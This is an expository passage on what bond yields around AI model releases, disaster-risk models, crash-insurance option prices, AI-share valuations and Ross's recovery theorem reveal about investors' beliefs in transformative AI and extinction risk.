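The level of interest rates depends on too many things to isolate the effect of AI. In the latest version of their paper, from July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi instead study how US government bonds moved around the release of new AI models. If investors learn something about the future of AI from a release, and nothing else systematically happens at the same time, the average movement around many releases should reflect that news.

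The researchers took the major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to December 2025. This gave 30 dates, more than half of them in 2025. They tracked bond yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices, from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. Many of these windows overlap, so a simple average would count some days several times. Their main method is therefore a regression that attributes each day's change in yields to all the releases whose windows cover that day, then adds up the estimated daily effects.

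On a simple average, yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point) and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. The fall tended to begin 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which makes sense if some people had early access. The research group METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

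To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, and checked how often these produced changes as large. In a second test, they kept the release dates and shifted the bond data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This test accounts for labs timing releases in response to each other, but it excludes releases after 7 July 2025 because it needs data from long after each release.

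They also sorted the releases by how Metaculus users' median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system changed around each one. They labelled the 17 releases where the date moved earlier "faster" and the 13 where it moved later "slower". The table gives p-values, corrected for the number of different bonds tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields.

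| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 faster | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 slower | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is good for the faster releases but weak for all releases together, especially in the longer window, which Andrews and Farboodi prefer. The result for faster releases mostly holds up in their other checks. Yields still fell when they left out any one, two or three releases, though some omissions made the result statistically insignificant. This check matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which moved bond markets a great deal. The result for long-term bonds also held after controlling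 for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price did not move comparably.

### How large a change in belief

The move is in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' theory suggests for news that brings transformative AI closer. Andrews and Farboodi estimate its size with a model much like the formula above, which allows for a date after which money no longer matters, because of either extinction or a world without scarcity. They then compare rates for periods ten or more years ahead around releases with the same rates at other times. Greater uncertainty should lower the more distant rates by more. They find almost no such pattern and conclude that precautionary saving played little part.

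The remaining drop is 0.098 points. It could mean that the average release lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (the hazard) by 0.098 points, that it lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, assuming a risk aversion of 2, or some mixture of the two. Over 30 releases, the total drop would be 2.93 points if it all came from hazard, or 1.47 points if it all came from growth.

These totals are hard to believe. For the yearly probability of extinction or limitless abundance to fall by 2.93 points, it must have started at least that high, so investors in late 2022 would have seen at least a one-in-four chance of one or the other per decade. But the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the time, which is less than that yearly probability alone, before adding anything for impatience or growth. Multiplying by 30 also exaggerates the totals, because this part of the analysis averages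 over overlapping windows. And long-term real rates ended the period higher than they began, so events on other days outweighed any fall around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the estimates large and the model's assumptions restrictive.

### A test for outcomes in which money is worthless

Andrews and Farboodi also devised a test aimed directly at void outcomes. The price of a bond is the average stochastic discount factor over all outcomes, and in a void outcome that factor is zero. So the price can be split in two:

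price = chance that money still matters × average discounted value of the payment if it does.

The prices of two assets that pay on the same date are both proportional to the probability that the outcome isn't void. Dividing one price by the other cancels this probability, so the ratio doesn't depend on it. Suppose an ordinary 20-year bond costs 40 cents and an inflation-linked one costs 60 cents. If investors suddenly start to believe there is a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years and change no other belief, the prices drop to 36 and 54 cents, and the ratio is still two to three.

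If only extinction risk had changed around AI releases, the ratio of ordinary to inflation-linked bond prices would have stayed the same. The ratio rose for bonds with maturities of about nine years or longer, and the rise was marginally significant at nine years and clearer at longer maturities. Investors must therefore have changed their minds about something else, and the rise suggests that they expected less inflation in the long run.

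A change in the ratio shows that void outcomes are not the whole explanation, though their probability may have changed as well. A constant ratio with falling prices does not prove that extinction risk has risen, because greater impatience, or an abundance in which money became worthless, would also lower both prices by the same proportion. The test could still be useful after a frightening event. If long-term bonds of every kind fell by the same proportion, extinction would be one of only a few remaining explanations.

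### Other explanations for the fall

An earlier version of the same study covered only releases in 2023 and 2024 and also found that yields fell. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No", arguing that lower yields mean less expected growth or less fear of catastrophe. The 2026 version concludes from a similar fall that investors may well take transformative AI seriously, since they would otherwise have no reason to react. Both readings depend on a model of how beliefs affect yields, and economists now have several such models.

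*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which automation transfers workers' income to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households race to build up wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. High rates could therefore reflect competition for control of AI, even with no extinction risk.

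In Maresca's newer model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to over 20%. The safe rate depends on the prospects of the people who buy safe bonds, who may not be the people who gain from AI. If a saver with 1% impatience and a risk aversion of 1 expects their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the formula gives a real rate of zero, however fast the whole economy grows. Chow and colleagues argued in 2023 that inequality would matter little, because prices reflect investors in proportion to their wealth and the newly rich would want to spend. Maresca's result depends on the newly rich holding mostly shares and leaving the bond market to others.

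Andrews and Farboodi discuss two further explanations. Ricardo Caballero argues that gains from an AI boom go mainly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of what they receive, and the extra saving pushes rates down. Yields would still fall in this case even if everyone expected to be better off. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this second explanation, because the price of insurance against an American default mostly did not respond to the releases.

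None of these theories easily explains why yields fell around the faster releases but didn't rise around the slower ones. Andrews and Farboodi suggest the slower releases were still good news, but less so. On Metaculus, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 points around faster releases and 0.5 points around slower ones.

Daniel Björkegren grouped the releases differently and found that yields fell around closed models, which only their developers can run, and rose around open ones, which anyone can download. The rise might reflect a higher perceived risk of extinction, because open models are harder to control, or an expectation among ordinary bondholders that they will become richer, because open models might spread the gains from AI more widely. When Andrews and Farboodi added the releases of Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, the pattern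 for faster releases remained but was less significant.

If Maresca's newer model is even partly right, yields could fall while the risk of extinction rises. Suppose a release persuades savers that the annual risk of extinction is 0.1 percentage points higher, and also that AI will hold back their wages, slowing their consumption growth by 0.2 points a year. With a risk aversion of 1, the first change raises yields by 0.1 points and the second lowers them by 0.2, for a net fall of 0.1 points, almost exactly what Andrews and Farboodi found. The extra risk would not show up in the price ratio either, because the hazard cancels out of it.

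## Reading disaster risk from stocks and options

When investors fear a depression, they pay more for government bonds, which usually still pay out in hard times, and demand higher returns on shares, which do badly then. Economists use the gap between the two returns to infer how likely investors think an economic disaster is and how bad they expect it to be. Option prices are a more direct measure, because some options pay only after a crash. Economists developed these methods with wars and depressions in mind, so the methods suit survivable disasters much better than extinction.

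### The equity premium

From 1889 to 1978, American shares returned an average of 7.0% a year after inflation, and short-term government debt returned 0.8%. Shares are riskier, so investors should expect a higher return for holding them. But Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed in 1985 that a standard model of cautious investors could account for at most 0.35 percentage points of the gap. Consumption grew by about 1.8% a year with little variation, so losses on shares seldom came when people were desperate for money. Economists call the unexplained gap the equity premium puzzle.

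Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, proposed that investors want compensation for the risk of a rare crash, which may not appear in our data. He added such a crash to Mehra and Prescott's model and searched for combinations of crash risk and risk aversion (γ) that gave realistic returns on both shares and government debt. The table shows four of them.

| Output lost in the crash | Yearly chance of a crash | γ needed |
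|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.4% | 8.9 |
| Half | 0.3% | 5.3 |
| Half | 0.1% | 6.7 |
| About 98% | 0.01% | 1.6 |

The same premium is therefore consistent with a bad crash every 70 years or a nearly total one every 10,000 years. Economists need evidence from outside the stock market to tell which of these risks the premium reflects.

*Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro, 2006) estimates the risk of economic disaster from the records of 35 countries. Output per person fell by 15% or more on 60 occasions in the twentieth century, usually over several years. Over 3,500 country-years, that is a 1.7% chance a year for each country. Most of these falls came with the two world wars and the Great Depression. The average fall was 29%, and the largest was 64%, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War.

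With a γ of 4 and no disasters, Barro's model gives an equity premium of about 0.2 points and a real interest rate of 12.7% on government bills. Adding disasters raises the premium to 5.4 points and lowers the interest rate to 3.5%. The actual figures for seven rich countries were about 7 points and less than 2%. The fit is decent but depends heavily on γ, since the premium is only 2.4 points at a γ of 3.

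*Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua, 2011) extended the data to 40 countries for output and 28 for consumption. In Jessica Wachter's 2013 model, the probability of disaster rises and falls over time, so share prices swing even when no disaster happens. Xavier Gabaix's 2012 model also allows for changes in how well each asset would hold its value in a disaster. Barro calculated that changes of only about a third of a percentage point in the yearly probability of disaster could explain the usual swings in share prices relative to earnings.

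### What a dollar is worth after a loss

All these models use the same rule for the value of money. A person with consumption C gets satisfaction from one more dollar in proportion to C^−γ. If a disaster destroys a fraction b of their consumption, they have C × (1 − b) left, so a dollar is worth

w = [C × (1 − b)]^−γ ÷ C^−γ = (1 − b)^−γ

times as much as before. A γ of 4 and a loss of 40% give the w of 7.7 used in earlier examples. The last column of the table shows the risk-neutral probability that results from a credence of 2%.

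| Loss of consumption | w if γ is 2 | w if γ is 4 | Risk-neutral probability if γ is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.8% |
| 40% | 2.8 | 7.7 | 14% |
| 64% | 7.7 | 60 | 55% |
| 90% | 100 | 10,000 | 99.5% |
| Void outcome | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The formula makes w grow without limit as the loss approaches 100%, but in a void outcome w is zero. The formula must therefore stop working at some loss short of 100%, though nobody knows which. A dollar can be worth 10,000 times its normal value only if courts, banks and shops survive.

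The average w across Barro's 60 collapses depends heavily on the few largest. At a γ of 4, the average is about 7.7, the same as for a single loss of 40%, although the average loss was only 29%. Five collapses of 58% or more account for almost half of that 7.7. Adding one 90% collapse to the list would raise the average w to about 170. If the added entry were an extinction instead, the average would fall slightly, to 7.6.

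So a price that covers both kinds of catastrophe can fall when the total risk rises. Suppose an investor with a γ of 4 sees a 2% chance of a disaster that cuts people's consumption by 40%, and no chance of extinction. For this investor, a contract that pays after any catastrophe has a risk-neutral probability of 14%. If the investor instead sees a 1% chance of the disaster and a 3% chance of extinction, the total risk doubles, but the risk-neutral probability drops to about 7%.

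Interest rates have a similar problem. In Barro's model, an extra point of yearly disaster probability lowers the real rate on government bills by 5.3 points, while by the formula in the previous section, an extra point of extinction hazard raises a real rate by one point. If people came to fear AI more and raised their estimates of disaster probability by 0.2 points and extinction hazard by one point, the two effects on interest rates would almost cancel, even though the added hazard would amount to a 26% chance of extinction over thirty years.

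Mehra and Prescott argued in 1988 that if investors feared a nuclear war, real interest rates should have moved with the danger. They said the danger must have been greater before the Cuban Missile Crisis than after it, yet interest rates had not moved accordingly. Barro replied that a nuclear war would probably also stop governments from paying their debts, "especially if it led to the end of the world", so the effect on interest rates could go either way. His reply is sound, but it also means that steady interest rates during a nuclear crisis are weak evidence of how afraid people were.

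Money can also lose part of its value in a disaster that people survive. Barro judged that governments partly defaulted on their short-term debt in 25 of the 60 collapses, mostly through inflation. A contract that pays a fixed number of dollars is therefore worth less in a disaster than the formula implies. With Barro's assumptions about default, the average w for such a contract is about 6 instead of 7.7.

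### From moderate losses to extreme ones

Pindyck and Wang (2013), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, tried to find out what financial markets expect without using any history of disasters. They built a model of an economy in which sudden shocks destroy part of the capital stock, meaning productive assets such as factories and equipment. They then chose the size and frequency of the shocks to match American data from 1947 to 2008, including the average, the spread and the lopsidedness of returns on shares. The result was a shock every 1.4 years on average, with a typical loss of 4%. The chance of at least one shock with a loss greater than L over T years is

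1 − exp[−0.734 × T × (1 − L)^23.17].

For a loss of 15% or more, this gives a probability of 1.7% a year, or 57% over fifty years. The yearly figure matches Barro's, which looks like good independent support for it.

In *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson used the formula to calculate the chance of very large shocks over two hundred years. It was 1.6 in 100,000 for a shock that destroys more than half of all capital, and one in a hundred trillion for one that destroys 80% or more. Hanson repeated the calculation with an exponent of 6.27, which Barro and Tao Jin had estimated from past collapses in consumption, instead of 23.17. The chance of a shock that destroys 95% of capital was still only one in a million. He acknowledged that markets wouldn't price extinction, since it destroys every asset and investor, but asked how likely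 extinction could be if a loss of 95% was almost impossible.

We can check this extrapolation against past disasters. The next table compares Pindyck and Wang's formula with Barro's count at increasing sizes of loss.

| Loss of at least | Pindyck and Wang's formula | Barro's count, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | once in 59 years | once in 58 years |
| 30% | once in 5,300 years | once in 146 years |
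| 45% | once in 1.4 million years | once in 350 years |

Pindyck and Wang's shocks are sudden losses of capital in one country during a peaceful period, while many of Barro's collapses lasted for years. That difference in what they measure seems too small to explain a gap of several thousandfold. More likely, frequent small shocks largely determined the exponent of 23.17, and such shocks contain little information about world wars.

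A better exponent improves the fit but still predicts too few extreme losses. Barro and Jin estimated an exponent of 6.86 for collapses in output. If that applied to Barro's 60 collapses, about three would have been losses of 45% or more. There were ten, all in or around the Second World War. Barro and Liao (2020), in *Rare Disaster Probability and Options Pricing*, report that two exponents fit Barro and Jin's data better, one for losses up to about 29% and another for larger losses. The second is smaller, which makes extreme losses more common.

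So the worst disasters in the record seem to have had a different cause from the ordinary ones, and a curve fitted to the ordinary ones missed them. Hanson added a note to his post accepting that the method could fail this way. His question about extinction has some force for dangers that come in every size, such as epidemics, where a total loss should be rarer than a 95% loss. It has much less force for an AI system that escapes human control, if the likely results are a minor incident or everyone's death. There would then be few mid-sized disasters from which to estimate the chance of the largest.

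### Crash insurance

Hanson also challenged people who disagreed with these low odds to buy options that pay off mainly in huge disasters. A put option lets its owner sell at a fixed price, called the exercise price. If a share index stands at 100, a put with an exercise price of 50 pays only if the index ends below 50, and pays 10 if it ends at 40. Such a put is "far out of the money", and its price is roughly the cost of insurance against a crash.

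Backus, Chernov and Martin (2011), in *Disasters implied by equity index options*, used option prices to see whether investors expect disasters like those in Barro's data. The economic record shows how often disasters actually happened, while options show risk-neutral probabilities, so the paper compared the stochastic discount factors, option prices and distributions of consumption growth that each source implies. It found that investors allow for disasters, but for milder ones than the historical record contains.

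Seo and Wachter (2016), in *Option prices in a model with stochastic disaster risk*, resolved most of this disagreement by letting the probability of disaster change over time. In their model, investors lose money whenever other investors become more afraid of a disaster, even if none follows, and these losses also affect option prices. With this change, a model with disasters based on international records of large falls in consumption could match both option prices and share volatility.

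Barro and Liao turned the same idea into a formula. If the put matures within a few months and pays only after a large fall, its price as a share of the index is approximately

constant × p × T × ε^(1 + α − γ),

where p is the yearly probability of a disaster, T is the time to maturity in years and ε is the exercise price as a fraction of the current index. The exponent α describes how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger, and a smaller α means more extreme ones. The price is proportional to T because the chance of one rare event roughly doubles when the period doubles. Barro and Liao add a second term for the possibility that p will suddenly jump.

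They tested the formula on month-end option prices for the S&P 500 from 1994 to 2018 and for six foreign indices over shorter periods. As predicted, option prices rose almost exactly in proportion to maturity. The average disaster probability was 6.2% a year for the United States, higher than the 3% to 4% that economists had estimated from the historical record. It peaked at 42% in late 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and was about 1% in early 2017. The probabilities moved nearly in step across countries, so investors seem to have worried mostly about a global disaster.

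Barro and Liao's calculation also shows how much the higher value of money in a crash raises the price of crash insurance. With an α of 7 and a γ of 3.5, the risk-neutral probability is 5 times the true one for a put that pays after a 10% fall, 12 times for a 30% fall and 40 times for a 50% fall. Someone who ignored this would think buyers were foolish to pay so much. Barro and Liao point out that the sellers earn a comfortable income almost all the time but suffer terribly when money is scarcest.

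The 6.2% depends on the assumption that γ is 3. Option prices can't confirm this, because the way they vary with the exercise price depends only on α − γ. Investors who expect worse disasters but are less risk-averse will pay the same for each put as more risk-averse investors who expect milder ones. With Barro and Liao's estimates for all seven indices together, the probability is 6.1% if γ is 3, about 8% if it is 2 and about 5% if it is 4. They rule out a γ as large as α, because the average value of a dollar in a disaster would then be infinite, and so would the price of every put. Ross's recovery theorem is an attempt to separate belief from risk aversion without assuming a value of γ.

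Options could still provide a useful warning about AI, because the price of far-out-of-the-money puts should rise quickly if investors began to fear that AI-run cyberattacks would cause a depression within months. But the evidence is weakest for the worst outcomes. Barro and Liao used no exercise price below half the current index, and even at that level trades are so rare that their figures come from a dealer's estimates. For a put that pays only after a 90% fall, the formula gives a risk-neutral probability more than 11,000 times the true one. A buyer would pay the price this implies only if they trusted the seller, the exchange and the currency to survive.

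This also answers Hanson's challenge, and Cowen's advice that people who fear AI should buy puts. Puts make sense for someone who expects a survivable disaster, or who expects other investors to panic in time, but not for someone who expects extinction without warning.

### Shares that rise in value after an AI takeover of work

Crash insurance protects investors against a general fall in share prices. AI might instead make some shares very valuable while leaving most people poorer. AI shares would then work as insurance, and their high price could be a sign that investors fear this outcome.

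Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, makes this argument in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026). In the paper, a "singularity" is a sudden jump in what AI can produce that raises total consumption by 50%. A typical household's share of the total falls by half, because the owners of private AI companies take the rest. The household therefore consumes 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of what it did before, and with a γ of 4, a dollar is worth 1 ÷ 0.75⁴, or about 3.2, times as much to it.

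AI companies start with 15% of all dividends, and the singularity raises their portion to 32%. Total dividends also grow by half, so each dollar of AI dividends becomes $3.20, while each dollar from other companies becomes $1.20. AI shares therefore pay the household the most when it most needs money. Chen calculates how much investors would pay for shares relative to their yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Share of singularities that end in extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
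|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1% chance of a singularity roughly doubles the valuation of AI shares compared with other shares. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. He treats this as only suggestive, because the NASDAQ includes many companies outside AI and higher earnings explain part of the rise.

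Extinction risk lowers the valuation because nobody collects dividends after extinction. The third and fifth rows are almost identical, and in both the chance of a singularity that people survive is 0.8% a year. The price can show roughly how likely investors think such a singularity is, but not how much extinction risk they see in addition. An investor who thought extinction was becoming more likely would pay less for AI shares, as would one who thought AI was overhyped.

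The premium in this model arises because households can't buy founders' stakes, shares in private companies or shares in companies that don't exist yet, so they crowd into the few AI companies whose shares they can buy. If they could buy the rest, they could insure themselves fully and most of the premium would disappear. The premium would also shrink if investors expected the government to tax the winners and compensate everyone else, because they would need less insurance. AI shares would then fall even if investors' beliefs about AI stayed the same.

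The model fails in the same way as Barro and Liao's formula when the danger is severe. In one example, output rises tenfold and the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so its consumption halves. Even if the chance of this happening is only 0.5% a year, the model gives an infinite price for AI shares.

AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface and most of an appendix. In the preface, Chen says that one proposition, about households choosing to block AI development, is wrong as stated because it mishandles extinction. The agents set consumption in an extinction to zero, but he says it should be undefined. With zero consumption, the rule for the value of money would make a dollar infinitely valuable, even though nobody would be left to value it. The share prices above avoid this problem because the agents set the payoff after extinction to zero.

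### Advice to ignore existential risk

If no investment pays out after an extinction, perhaps investors should ignore the risk. Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, gave this advice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. In *Rising Risk Of A Nuclear Apocalypse*, he put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war at 10% over the next twelve months but told investors to stay optimistic about shares. Business Insider quoted the note as saying that the size and composition of their portfolios would "become irrelevant" if a missile was heading their way.

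The economist Willem Buiter disagreed. He accepted that nobody can insure against the apocalypse but argued that the risk still affects what a share is worth today (Buiter 2022). A share's fair value is the value today of the dividends that investors expect, he explains in the full reply (reprinted in Daily Maverick), and a nuclear war would end those dividends. If investors had underestimated the danger, shares were overpriced, in what he called an "apocalypse-denial bubble". The bubble could burst without any war, and anyone who had bet against shares would then profit.

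An example shows where each of them is right. Suppose a share pays a steady dividend and investors want a 4% annual return, so they pay 25 times the dividend. A 10% chance of extinction within the next year, with no danger after that, should lower the price by 10%, to 22.5 times the dividend. If the danger continued at 10% a year indefinitely, the price should fall to about 6 times the dividend. Bonds would also lose value, because they would be just as worthless as shares after a war.

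Berezin is right that extinction risk alone gives no reason to move money from shares to bonds, though it is a reason to save less. Buiter is right about what the price should be, but profiting from a bet against shares, like profiting from reselling a contract on extinction, depends on other investors becoming alarmed in time.

Berezin's advice also assumes that nothing survives the disaster. A limited nuclear war could leave governments, banks and most people in place, and portfolios would then matter a great deal. Neither shares nor government bills have been safer in every disaster. In the countries for which Barro had data, shares lost 15% a year after inflation in the Great Depression, while bills gained 7.5%. In the Second World War, shares lost 13.5% a year and bills lost 18%. An investor who fears a survivable AI disaster also needs to consider which assets would keep their value.

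If enough professional investors reason as Berezin did, market prices could leave out extinction risk entirely. They could also leave out much of the risk of survivable disasters if investors treat the two alike. A calm stock market would then be weak evidence that investors consider AI safe, because some may be deliberately ignoring the danger.

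## Separating belief from risk aversion with the recovery theorem

Barro and Liao could turn option prices into a probability of disaster only after assuming how risk-averse investors are. In 2015 the financial economist Stephen Ross published a theorem that seemed to make that assumption unnecessary. Ross proved that, under certain conditions, state prices alone determine both how likely investors think each outcome is and how much they value a dollar in it. He proposed using this result to find the market's probability of a catastrophe. Economists had generally thought that prices alone could not reveal that probability.

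### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to an economy that is always in one of a fixed list of states, such as eleven different levels of a share index. Each pair of states i and j has a price, which is what people in state i would pay for a dollar delivered next period if the economy is then in state j. These prices depend on the current state but not on the date.

Ross then makes three assumptions. There is no arbitrage, meaning that nobody can make a riskless profit for nothing, which rules out negative prices. The economy can get from any state to any other, though it may take several steps. And the stochastic discount factor has a special form that Ross calls transition independence. For a move from state i to state j, it equals

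δ × u(j) ÷ u(i),

where u is the value of a dollar in each state and δ is a constant discount for impatience.

Transition independence is the demanding assumption. It means that, apart from the discount for waiting, a dollar is worth the same every time the economy returns to a given state, such as a boom after a slump. This holds if people care only about their current consumption and the state determines how much they consume.

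### The eigenvalue argument

Let f be the probability investors assign to a move. The state price is then

p(i→j) = δ × u(j) ÷ u(i) × f(i→j).

With eleven states there are 121 prices and 121 unknowns: 110 probabilities (the eleven in each row must add up to one), ten relative values of a dollar, and δ. Without transition independence, 121 discount factors would replace the ten relative values and δ, and the prices could not determine all the unknowns.

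Matching numbers of equations and unknowns do not guarantee a single answer, so the proof needs another step. Solving the equation for the probability gives

f(i→j) = p(i→j) × u(i) ÷ [δ × u(j)].

The economy must end up in some state, so these probabilities add up to one across all j. If z stands for 1 ÷ u, that condition becomes

sum over j of p(i→j) × z(j) = δ × z(i), for every state i.

z describes an asset whose price is always the same fraction, δ, of what it pays in the current state. This makes z an eigenvector of the price table, with eigenvalue δ. A table of this size usually has eleven eigenvectors, but the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one has all positive entries, provided that every state connects to every other. z must be that eigenvector, because a dollar can't have a negative value.

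Two states are enough to see it work. Suppose the economy is either calm or tense. A calm year leads to another calm one 90% of the time, and a tense year is equally likely to lead to either. A dollar is worth 1.2 times as much in a tense year, and δ is 0.98. An analyst sees only the prices these produce:

| State now | Price of a dollar if next year is calm | If next year is tense |
|---|---|---|
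| Calm | 88.20 cents | 11.76 cents |
| Tense | 40.83 cents | 49.00 cents |

The analyst sets z to 1 in the calm state and calls its tense value t. The two rows say that

0.8820 + 0.1176t = δ and 0.4083 + 0.4900t = δt.

Substituting the first into the second gives a quadratic with solutions t = 0.833 and t = −4.17, of which only the positive one makes sense. A dollar in the tense state is therefore worth 1 ÷ 0.833, or 1.2, and δ is 0.98. The probability of going from calm to tense is 0.1176 ÷ (0.98 × 1.2), or 10%, whereas the risk-neutral probability is 11.8%. The analyst can calculate all of this without knowing how risk-averse anyone is.

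The method gets its information from interest rates. A safe dollar costs 99.96 cents in the calm state and 89.83 cents in the tense one, so interest is close to zero in the calm state and 11% in the tense one. People in a tense year expect money to be worth less to them when calm returns, so they want a high rate to part with it now. Ross proved that if the safe rate is the same in every state, the method returns the risk-neutral probabilities, as though investors had no aversion to risk. The correction for the value of money therefore depends entirely on how interest rates differ between states, most of which the economy is not in.

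### Ross's estimate for April 2011

An option market shows prices only from the state the economy is in today, which is one row of the table. To estimate the other rows, Ross used options with different maturities. The price of a dollar paid in state j after two quarters is a sum over the states the economy might pass through on the way. Each term is the price of reaching one of those states times the price of going from there to j. Ross took a bank's quotes for S&P 500 options on 27 April 2011, with maturities from three months to three years, and searched for the eleven-state table that best reproduced them all.

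The state price was 2.3 cents for the lowest state, which covers six-month falls of more than 32%. Under the theorem, a dollar there was worth 1.86 times its current value. Dividing 0.023 by 1.86 gives a probability of 1.2%. Ross compared such figures with a historical estimate from 5,000 artificial half-years, which he built by drawing months at random from 1960 to 2010.

| Fall in the S&P 500 within six months | Recovered probability | Historical estimate |
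|---|---|---|
| More than 26% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| More than 32% | 1.2% | 0.08% |

Investors thus seem to have thought a crash was at least ten times as likely as history suggested. But part of the gap comes from the historical estimate, because drawing months independently breaks up the runs of bad months that make a crash. The index lost about 43% in the six months to February 2009, which falls within his sample period, yet only four of his 5,000 artificial half-years were worse than −32%.

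The recovered figures are also fragile, as Ross acknowledged, and he called the exercise illustrative. His state prices implied a three-year interest rate of 7.9%, far above market rates at the time. The recovered discount factor δ was 1.0018 a quarter, which would mean that people prefer to wait for their money. With monthly data it was 0.9977, which is more plausible because it is below one.

A more basic problem for anyone interested in catastrophe is that every fall beyond the lowest level on the list goes into the same state, so a 35% crash and a 95% crash get the same value of a dollar, 1.86. Ross's 2011 draft describes this as indifference between the really calamitous and the even more calamitous. By the formula used in models of rare disasters, a dollar could be worth 60 times its normal value after a 64% loss of consumption. Barro and Liao's estimates imply that the risk-neutral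 probability of a 30% fall is about 12 times the true one, compared with less than twice in Ross's results. Applied to a state price of 2.3 cents, their factor would give a probability of about 0.2% instead of 1.2%. The theorem replaces an assumed value for risk aversion with another assumption that gives a very different answer.

### Other beliefs that fit the same prices

In *Misspecified Recovery*, Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2015) asked what the eigenvalue method finds when transition independence fails. In the two-state economy, an investor in a calm year pays 11.76 cents for a dollar if the next year is tense and 88.20 cents for a dollar if it is calm. These prices fit a 10% probability of a tense year, with discount factors of 1.176 for a tense year and 0.98 for a calm one. They also fit a 20% probability of a tense year, with discount factors of 0.588 and 1.1025.

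In general, anyone can multiply the probabilities in a row by positive numbers h, provided that the new ones still add up to one, and divide the discount factors by the same numbers. The prices don't change. Multiplied together year after year, the h's form what mathematicians call a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. So prices fix the stochastic discount factor only up to a martingale. Borovička and colleagues show that any discount factor in this setting splits into

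δ × z(i) ÷ z(j) × h(i→j).

The eigenvalue method finds δ and z correctly and treats whatever is left as belief. It returns f × h, which equals the investors' true probabilities only if h is 1 for every move.

Hansen's *Remarks on Identification, Recovery and Martingales* describes recovery as a special case of the identification problem, and says that confusion about this has persisted despite many formal papers. Transition independence selects one pair of beliefs and discount factors, but we cannot confirm from prices that this pair is the right one.

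### Why permanent losses break the method

Many economists think h is far from 1, because some economic losses are permanent. Suppose consumption has a 2% chance each year of falling by 40% and never recovering, and the same risk continues from the lower level after each fall. With a risk aversion of 4, a dollar is worth 7.7 times as much after each fall as before it. The two states are "a disaster happened this year" and "no disaster happened".

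A disaster next year is equally likely and equally painful in both states, so the two rows of the price table are identical. The interest rate is then the same in both states, and the method returns the risk-neutral probability, 13.6%. An analyst would report that investors expect a disaster about every seven years, when they expect one every fifty. The method errs because the value of a dollar depends on how many disasters have already happened, which isn't part of the state.

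If consumption instead bounced back after a year, the value of a dollar would depend only on the current state, and the method would recover the 2%. Interest rates would be extremely high in the disaster year, because everyone would want to borrow against the recovery. If there is no such spike, the method implies that investors are not very risk-averse, but they might just not expect a recovery.

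Adding a state for each level of consumption doesn't solve this if consumption can keep growing or shrinking, because the list of states never ends and the uniqueness result no longer applies. Ross gives an example where consumption grows at a random rate, and credits Xavier Gabaix with pointing out the problem. Infinitely many eigenvectors are positive, each with its own set of beliefs, and we can't tell from prices which set is right.

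Even if every loss is temporary, h varies in models where investors have recursive preferences, which means that they care about news of the distant future as well as what they consume now. QuantEcon's online lecture *Misspecified recovery* calculates the effect in a well-known model by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron that has both permanent losses and recursive preferences. Consumption in the model grows by about 1.8% a year. Risk-neutral probabilities lower the long-run average of the predictable part of that growth by 2.8 percentage points a year, and the recovered probabilities lower it by 3.3. In this model, recovery leaves the analyst further from investors' beliefs than making no correction for risk.

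### Tests against later returns

Under transition independence, h is always 1, and the stochastic discount factor is the reciprocal of the return on a bond that matures in the very distant future. No other investment can then have a higher expected logarithmic return, which governs long-run growth. Borovička and colleagues derive this result from earlier work on the fastest-growing portfolio. Over the past century, American shares have outgrown long-term government bonds by several percentage points a year. If transition independence held, investors must have expected shares to grow no faster than very long-term bonds, perhaps because they feared crashes that did not happen.

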